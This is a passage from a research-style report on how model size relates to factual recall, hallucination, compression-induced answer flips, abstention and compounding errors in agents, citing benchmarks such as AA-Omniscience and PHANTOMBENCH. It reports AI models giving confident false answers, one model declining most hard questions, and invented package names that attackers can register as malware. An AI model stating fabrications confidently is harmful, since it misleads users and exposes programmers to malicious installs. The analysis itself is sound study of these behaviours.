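The first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer. The text said a model's score on a tier could be negative, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This floor mostly helped small models, which made more wrong guesses and declined to answer less often. Without it, the average score fell from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models below 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion. R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815.

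The critics also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong, including about a quarter of those on computer scientists. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Another counted "databases" as a wrong answer for a researcher best known for his work on them. After correcting both problems, the critics estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. They considered this estimate unreliable too, because it had changed so much with the method.

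Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days and posted it without review. He agreed that the method could not yet measure closed models reliably. The revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters, and drops 89 faulty questions, leaving 1,311. It also gives ranges for closed models instead of single figures, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

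The findings about open models were much more robust. The critics found that accuracy rose by about 15 points per tenfold increase in size in every reasonable subset they tried, including models of at most 30 billion parameters. They also confirmed that scores at a given size had not improved over time. They agreed that total parameters were the better predictor for mixture-of-experts models, but thought Li's R² figures exaggerated the difference.

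One remaining weakness is that all of the hardest questions come from the same two sources. Li also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which probably makes the effect of size look more regular than it is. The revised score counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older model declined 15%. Sonnet 4's lower score may therefore reflect caution more than missing facts.

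The revised score therefore measures capability, in the sense of what a model can recall, while the discarded penalty measured something closer to reliability. With the penalty, the smallest models averaged −0.39, or about 39 more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions.

### Skills have improved at small sizes, but recall has not

Li's results seem to conflict with a well-known claim that models of a given size improve very quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Using five common benchmarks, the paper found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3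 months, so the size needed for a given score halved in the same time. Li uses a later figure of about 3.5 months.

In Li's data, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points to its test score. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months for obscure facts, scores among models of the same size should rise by about 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

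Li made the same calculation for four published benchmarks, using scores that the models' developers had reported:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, harder version) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |
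| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 100 | 0.13 points |

Models of a fixed size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. SimpleQA is useful support for Li because other researchers wrote its questions, though ten models are a small sample.

The seven-month lag that Epoch AI found for models that run on a single graphics card is based on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the two tests in the table on which models of a fixed size improve fastest. The lag on a test of obscure facts would probably be much longer and not shrink over time.

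Li says his result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence think this claim is too strong, because the law was never meant to cover the recall of facts. They also doubt the law itself, because the researchers who proposed it calibrated it with their own family of tiny models, and because part of the trend may come from developers using more and more computation to train small models.

### Why a missing fact becomes a false statement

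Ordinary training tends to make a model that lacks a fact state something false rather than leave the fact out. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why this happens. The argument is about pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word. It applies even if the training text contains no errors.

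They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one. Take all the plausible texts a model could write, and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts like those in the training data and half are random errors, and the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if the probability it gives to that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

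- error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ is the gap between the share of the training distribution that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Training to predict the next word pushes these shares together, so δ should be close to zero, which is a weak form of calibration.

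The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake on the test. If the model labels an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes write it. If the model labels valid texts as errors, it has given them probabilities below the threshold. A calibrated model writes texts from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training data. But there are few valid texts below the threshold, and each has a tiny probability, so most of what the model writes from there must be errors.

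A model cannot recognise a fact that follows no pattern unless it has seen that fact. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model cannot tell the correct date from the other 364. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the share of such missing facts from the facts that appear exactly once. If many of the birthdays in a large sample of text occur only once, the next birthday someone asks about is quite likely to be missing from the sample.

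For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability:

- hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. Suppose 20% of birthdays appear once, m is 364, N is 1 billion and δ is zero. The two middle terms are then about 0.5 percentage points each, so the model will hallucinate on at least 18.9% of birthday questions. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can keep the rate to about 20%, so the lower limit is close to the best such a model can do.

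The setting is simplified in that each fact has only one correct wording and questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments that largely confirm the relationship. The limit also applies only to calibrated models. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, and later training can move a model in that direction, although Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods discourage it.

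### Errors that a larger model would avoid

The limit on hallucination does not depend on the number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters cannot recall a birthday missing from its training data any better than a model with a billion. More training data would help, and so would letting the model look up the answer.

Other errors arise because a model is too limited to represent a pattern that the data does contain. Kalai and colleagues show that if every model of a certain type misclassifies many texts, every model of that type must also make many errors when generating text. Their example is the trigram model, an early language model that predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both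 cases, so it makes the same prediction for each and is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

Modern models can have similar blind spots. They divide text into tokens instead of letters, which makes it hard for them to count the letters in a word. Adding parameters does not necessarily fix this kind of problem.

Book and article references differ in that most appear many times in training text, so few should be missing, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less well than a database. Their theorems don't cover how this changes with size, but the storage experiments suggest that a smaller network would do worse, since it has less room for details that occur only moderately often.

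The effect of size therefore depends on how common a fact is. Small models can store the most common facts, and no model can store facts missing from its training data. Size matters for the facts in between, which a large model retains and a small one does not, as in the third to fifth tiers of Li's test. A small model will give more wrong answers about these facts unless it declines to answer.

### What compression changes

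Developers can also shrink an existing model by quantisation or by pruning, which removes parameters or whole layers. They usually compare the smaller model's benchmark scores with those of the original. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this check can miss large changes. They counted "flips", questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Across six ways of quantising a model and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped.

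Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 600 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right. Compression changes 5% of the right answers, so 30 become wrong. It also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers, and half of those 60 become right by chance. The score is still 600, but 60 answers have switched between right and wrong.

A model is less confident in its wrong answers, so quantisation changes them more often than its right ones. Quantisation shifts the model's probabilities slightly, which can reverse a close choice. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the chosen answer's probability exceeded the runner-up's by an average of 0.72 when the answer was right and 0.49 when it was wrong.

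Small models usually changed more than large ones. These are the results for one common 4-bit method on MMLU:

| Model | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 6.0% | 19.4% |

The pattern has exceptions, such as Yi 34B, which changed more of its answers than Yi 6B did with one 8-bit method. The share of answers that flipped also depended on the task. On multi-step mathematical word problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped even for large models, compared with only 2% to 4% on easier trivia questions. Pruning had a similar effect. Flips increased steadily as the researchers removed more of a model, even while its accuracy hardly changed.

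A compressed model with many flips could still give the same answers on every run, but the original model's results no longer show where it will fail. A company that had learned which invoices to send to its clerk would have to learn this again for the compressed model. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the job. But when GPT-4 graded replies in open conversation, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

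*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates flips into gains and losses:

- new score = old score + flips × (2g − 1) / number of questions

Here g is the share of flips that are gains. When g is one half, the score stays the same however many answers flip. Measuring how closely a compressed model follows the original can therefore show how much the model has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse.

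In the largest recent test, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 19 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies, and counted how often a copy's most likely next token differed from the original's given the same preceding text. This share was almost equal to the total variation between the two models, which is the amount of probability that compression shifts from some tokens to others. If a copy shifts 5% of the probability on average, its top choice changes at about 5% of positions.

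With simple rounding to 4 bits per parameter, the study's typical figures imply that roughly 4% to 19% of top choices change, depending on the model and the text. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% do. Many of these changes may be harmless, such as a switch to a synonym. Almeida Felicio does not measure how many lead to a different final answer.

Some answers would change even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far small decision-making models can shrink, describes work that first counts the answers that change when the software is switched or restarted, or when requests are grouped differently. Only changes beyond that number count as an effect of quantisation. A company comparing two versions of a model should do the same, or it may blame compression for ordinary variation between runs.

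Quantisation can also destroy stored facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, reducing the parameters to 8 bits did not lower the models' capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At 4 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model would hold about 0.26 gigabytes of facts instead of 0.75. By these figures, an 8-bit model can hold more facts than a 4-bit model with twice as many parameters, although both take up the same memory. That is a reason to be careful with the 4-bit models common on laptops. However, the researchers tested only one method of quantisation, on models filled close to their limit, and a model with spare capacity might lose less.

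### Distillation and confident errors

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student may learn to answer as confidently as the teacher without having room to store the same facts. Suppose a teacher answers 90 out of 100 questions about minor museums correctly and declines the other ten. In the student's training data, such questions nearly always get a definite answer. If the student can store only 40 of the answers but also declines just ten questions, it will give 50 wrong answers in the same confident tone.

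Work by Kalai and colleagues gives this worry some theoretical support. They prove a lower limit on hallucination that applies even when every reply in the training dialogues is either correct or an admission of ignorance, a setting they compare to distillation. A teacher's example alone therefore cannot stop a calibrated student from inventing facts that the dialogues did not cover, even if the teacher always declines when it should. Further training aimed at the gaps in the student's own knowledge might prevent this.

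A student model may also copy its teacher's specific mistakes. Li compared the wrong answers that different models gave to obscure questions. When two models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 2% of the time on average, and the median rate was zero. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models in 36% to 50% of such cases. Li thinks Baidu probably trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs.

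This evidence is indirect. Shared mistakes would show only that false statements can pass from one model to another, not that distillation makes a student more confident than its knowledge justifies. The comparisons also often rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, and Benjamin and Lawrence warn that differences in answering style can distort comparisons between companies.

One reader of the critique asked whether distilled models might recall more facts than their size suggests. Another doubted it, because a distilled model has no more room for facts than any other model of its size, but neither had tested this. A direct test would be to train two models of the same size, one on a teacher model's answers and one on ordinary text, and compare how often each gives a confident wrong answer to questions about facts it hasn't learned.

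## Whether small models admit what they do not know

A small model stores fewer facts than a large one, but it needn't make more false statements, because it can decline questions it cannot answer. Accuracy doesn't show whether it declines them. Suppose two models each answer 20 of 100 questions correctly, and one declines the remaining 80 while the other gets them wrong. Both have an accuracy of 20%, but a user who can't check the answers is better off with the first model, because all the answers it gives are correct, compared with a fifth of the second model's.

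### A test in which models may decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and guessing separately. The researchers, who work for the language model testing company Artificial Analysis, used software to draw 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and programming. Each question has one short answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

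The models have no tools or reference material. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Another language model then sorts the responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. An answer of 25 to the coke question is partly correct, because it is right but not precise enough. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then:

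- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it describes what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly. At 100% it gives a wrong answer to every one of them, and at 0% it never does. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the net score can also be written as:

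- net score = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

A model can therefore raise its net score by giving more correct answers or by guessing less. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper, because only three scored above zero. But every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%.

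Jackson and colleagues ran the full test once per model, because ten repeats with a sample of models gave almost identical net scores. This shows that net scores are stable, but not that a model declines the same questions every time.

### How the denominator changes the verdict

How two models in the 2025 paper compare depends on how errors are counted. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheap hosted model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

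Haiku failed to answer 84% of the questions correctly, and 26% of 84% is about 22%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Ignoring partly correct answers, it attempted 38% of the questions (16% correct and 22% wrong), and about 58% of those attempts were wrong. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives:

| Measure | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16% | 39% |
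| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 26% | 81% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | 49% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 58% | 56% |
| Net score | −6 | −10 |

Haiku's hallucination rate is a third of GPT-5's. It answers about half as large a share of all questions wrongly, but a slightly larger share of the answers it gives are wrong. Because of Haiku's caution, a company that sends every question to the model would have about half as many errors to correct as with GPT-5. But someone reading a single answer has no more reason to believe it if it came from Haiku.

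Haiku has a higher net score than GPT-5 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, though both models then score below a model that never answers. If the penalty were less than about 0.83 of the reward, GPT-5 would score higher than Haiku.

Because Haiku's size is secret, the comparison doesn't show that having fewer parameters makes a model more cautious.

### Small and large models on the test

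Among open models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with size, as it did in Li's test of obscure facts. The hallucination rate is much less closely related to size. In the 2025 paper, Llama 3.1 405B had a low rate, while gpt-oss-120b had a high one despite scoring well on general intelligence tests. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post on arrowtsx.dev, argues that larger models hallucinate more, citing rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and 28% for GLM-5.2 (753 billion). But the two models come from different companies, and differences in training could explain the gap just as well.

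Even two of the most capable small models have done badly on the test. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported net scores of −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with −10 for two settings of GPT-5, which they roughly matched in general intelligence. Net scores don't show how much of this gap comes from missing facts and how much from guessing. But a score of −42 means that Qwen3.5 27B answered at most 29% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of at least 42%, so it was short of facts and also guessed often.

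In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page gives the new total as 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on this version, so its results are not comparable with the earlier ones. These are the leading results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page as of early November 2026:

| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
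|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 69% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the net score formula. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but guessed so much less often that its net score was higher. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The best large models can therefore now combine wide knowledge with a tendency to decline rather than guess, whereas in November 2025 the highest net score was 4.8.

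Artificial Analysis no longer uses the net score in its overall intelligence index. It counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately, giving accuracy twice the weight.

### The argument that small models have an easier task

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that a small model can recognize its limits more easily than a larger one. When asked a question in Māori, a model that has learned no Māori can say so, while one that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The paper adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

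The argument works best when a model lacks a whole subject and can easily recognise questions about it. Most gaps in a small model's knowledge are more scattered. It may have stored the founding years of some universities but not others, and the wording of a question doesn't show whether it has stored the answer. For most subjects, then, a small model is like the model that knows some Māori.

To decline the right questions, a model needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A model that is right 16% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 16% confidence in every answer, but identical scores give it no basis for choosing which questions to decline.

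Small models have some ability to admit what they do not know, but they use it poorly. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the scores each model gave, before it wrote anything, to the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an admission such as "unsure". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in about 98% of cases.

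The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the order of processing inside the network. The parts that favour answering act before the parts that favour declining, which often act too weakly to reverse the earlier push. A simple classifier using the activity of these parts made the right choice 12 percentage points more often, so some false answers occurred because the model did not use information it had.

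Within each family, the larger models usually separated the two kinds of question better, which is the opposite of what the Māori argument suggests. However, many of the questions were unanswerable for everyone, because they asked about things nobody knows or came with a passage that lacked the answer. Recognising such a question is different from a model recognising that it lacks a particular fact.

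### Knowing less or guessing more

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem by testing knowledge about random people, places, companies and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each subject that included three specific details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Their software first checked whether the response resembled the subject's Wikipedia description and then checked the three details.

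On the questions they answered, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 11.91% for larger closed models. When they described the right thing, the small models got about half of the details wrong, and the larger closed models got about a quarter wrong.

But the denominator contains only attempted questions, so a model's result depends heavily on which questions it attempts. The published figures allow the same errors to be counted in three ways:

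| Model | Parameters | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions declined or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 31% | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 3% | 59% | 60% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 56% | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 38% | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1% | 24% | 24% | 98% |

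When it attempted an answer, Kimi K2 described the wrong subject half as often as gpt-oss-20b, but it hardly ever declined, so the two made about the same number of errors overall. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both recognised 38.8% of subjects, but Llama described the wrong subject about half as often because it declined far more often.

The last column, which resembles the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, separates guessing from missing knowledge. Taken together, the five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters declined 22% of questions and described the wrong thing on 44%. The ten open models with 70 billion or more declined 14% and were wrong on 23%. When they failed to describe the right subject, the small models gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and the large ones 62%. The small models' error rate was nearly twice as high almost entirely because they recognised fewer subjects,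 and only slightly because they guessed more readily.

The four-point gap between the groups is too small to mean much. The figures varied far more within each group, from 28% to 96% among the small models and from 15% to 98% among the large ones. They are also approximate, because the automatic check on this subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

### Questions about things that do not exist

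Another way to control for differences in knowledge is to ask about things that no model can know. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They dropped any that appeared in a collection of over 2 trillion tokens of text. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. They count every response that doesn't decline as a hallucination, and report hallucinations as a share of all questions asked.

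The results for two families of models, averaged over the four types of question, were:

| Model | Invented terms | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

Qwen 3 improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did about as badly on invented names as the smallest one. In the Llama pair, the smaller model was clearly better. The reversal appears in only two families, and Jung and Gonen don't establish its cause, so it is weak evidence that large models in general hallucinate more. It still shows that a larger model from the same developer is not always the safer choice.

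Differences between developers were even larger. On the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3% of questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. Further training can also change how often a model hallucinates without changing its size. Google's MedGemma 4B, which specialises in medicine, answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, while the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B answered 90%. Specialisation made other models hallucinate more. A legal version of Mistral 7B hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version.

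A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell real things from invented ones. The models that declined most often in this test, including Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, also tended to decline more questions about common, real things. Even when models declined, they still made false statements about something related in 11 of 64 responses.

The phrasing of a question also affects how often small models hallucinate. Six widely used small models hallucinated on 16% of questions when asked whether something existed, but on 33% when asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists. A user who doubts a term can therefore get a more dependable answer by first asking whether it is real. The results also have some bearing on real but obscure topics, because the models' rates of declining to answer about invented things correlated strongly with their rates for rare real things (0.76,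 compared with 0.32 for common ones).

In programming, a false answer can do direct harm. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that no programmer could fulfil as stated. Some were impossible in theory, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in an unlimited stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package or feature that doesn't exist. If a model writes installation instructions for an invented package, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

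| Size of model | Number of models | Impossible in theory | Invented packages and features | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or less | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Each percentage is the share of requests of that kind that produced a hallucination. Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at recognising invented packages. This difference makes sense if models learn well-known impossibilities from many discussions in their training text. An invented package, though, looks much like a real one that the model has rarely seen.

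The table probably overstates the effect of size, because the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within a model family are fairer, and their results differ. Qwen2.5-Coder's hallucination rate on all the impossible requests fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, share a training recipe, and both had a rate of 46%. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on invented packages and features (80% against 79%).

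Some small models did well. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated on 29% of the impossible requests, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested at 671 billion parameters. The low rates did not come from refusing everything, since the 17 models mistakenly refused only once in 1,547 responses to 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled.

About two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. Another fifth came with a warning that the request might be impossible or the package might not exist, but still included the code. Such warnings appeared in only 4% of hallucinations from the two oldest models, both with 7 billion parameters, but in 29% of those from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Software can warn of invented packages more dependably by looking up each name in the official registry.

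### Claims that larger models are less reliable

The best-known claim that size makes models less reliable comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They measured how much rewording a prompt changed the results, and how accuracy varied with how hard a task is for people. According to Chakrabarti's summary in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), they found that larger models were more capable but also gave confident wrong answers.

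A larger model can be more accurate and still make more errors if it declines fewer questions. In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50, while a larger one answers 60 correctly, gets 38 wrong and declines 2. The larger model has twice the accuracy and nearly twice as many errors, but the share of its answers that are wrong is almost the same (39% against 40%). The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it covers models from 2024 or earlier. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate shows that a highly capable model need not answer everything.

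More recently, Chakrabarti claimed that errors increase faster over the course of a response in larger models. He had eleven open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters write long answers, used Claude with web search to check each factual claim, and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from beginning to end. The three sets of prompts were requests for biographies, open-ended factual questions, and subjects that people had asked chatbots about.

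These are his results for two sizes of Qwen3, with the share at the end calculated from his estimates of the starting share and the relative rise:

| Prompts | Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1.7B | 90% | 6% | about 95% | 13% |
| Biographies | 32B | 14% | 230% | about 45% | 65% |
| Factual questions | 1.7B | 38% | 49% | about 57% | 52% |
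| Factual questions | 32B | 11% | 153% | about 28% | 75% |
| Chatbot subjects | 1.7B | 66% | 34% | about 88% | 27% |
| Chatbot subjects | 32B | 45% | 90% | about 85% | 37% |

Unsupported claims rose by a greater proportion for the larger model on all three sets, but it still made fewer of them at the start, at the end and overall. Chakrabarti's finding is therefore compatible with the usual finding that larger models make fewer factual errors. His title uses "reliability" to mean the rate at which a response gets worse, but someone choosing a model would normally care more about how many of its statements are wrong.

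The relative measure also exaggerates the effect of size. Chakrabarti reports that the rise grew as much as 39-fold with model size, which matches the two biography results. But 90% of the small model's claims were already unsupported at the start, so its rise could not have exceeded 11% even if every claim at the end had been unsupported.

There is other evidence that errors lead to further errors. In Qwen3 0.6B, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In Qwen3 8B, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer errors in both situations. After a supported claim, the chance that the next claim would be unsupported was 74% in the 0.6B model and 29% in the 8B model. After an unsupported claim, it was about 80% in the smaller model and about 50% in the larger one.

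Chakrabarti proposes that a model treats the text it has written as settled. Once it has written a false statement, its uncertainty about the next word returns to normal almost immediately, although its choices still differ from those of a stronger model for several more words. He tested this by using the stronger model to make those differences less variable while keeping their average size the same. In six models, this reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. The method needs the stronger model to score each possible word, so part of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

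The same process can make later errors harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty. One common method, semantic entropy, samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this signal was about 30% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. The later claims were also nearly four times as common.

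A larger model's lead also shrinks over the course of a response. On the chatbot subjects, the 32-billion-parameter model led the 1.7-billion-parameter one by about 21 percentage points at the start of a response and about 3 points at the end.

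## How small error rates grow over long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most 100-step tasks if a single mistake spoils the result. A small model may be only a point or two less accurate than a large one on single questions, but over a long task that difference can determine whether the small model is of any use.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a task takes n steps and an agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and every further step multiplies the chance by p again:

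- chance of completing the task = pⁿ

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 90%. Both figures come from multiplying the success rates of the steps within one run, much as pass^k multiplies success rates across separate runs.

Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

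- n = ln s / ln p

When an agent's success rate per step, p, is close to 1, the longest task it can complete with probability s has roughly ln(1/s)/(1 − p) steps. An agent with a tenth of the error rate per step can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long with the same probability of success.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
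|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

If an agent is 99.9% accurate per step, a company that needs 99% of its tasks done correctly can trust it only with tasks of up to ten steps.

In a hypothetical example, a small model makes the right tool call 98% of the time and a large one 99.5%. A test of single calls would show a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but in a coding session of 50 calls, the small model would finish without a mistake 36% of the time and the large one 78%.

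The formula applies only when the steps depend on each other. A model that reads 1,000 invoices is doing a short task 1,000 times, and misreading one doesn't affect the other 999. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to doubt small models as agents on long jobs, but not for batches of independent tasks like this one.

### Mistakes on steps a model can do

An agent can also fail a long task because it planned badly or lacked a fact. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed both causes by giving the models the plan and the knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −40, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and −28 after "chair".

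The researchers tested Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen 3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. By the formula above, its accuracy averaged at most 95.5% per turn. At a steady 99%, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

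Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer than smaller ones. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 would have scored about the same on a single-turn test, so this is good evidence that small models can lose reliability on work they are capable of doing. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain several circuits for the same operation, which would reduce errors, although taking a majority vote among several answers didn't help as much.

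Adding up numbers is an artificial task for a language model, since ordinary software does it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for handling long real-world tasks. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, several of which may be correct.

### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

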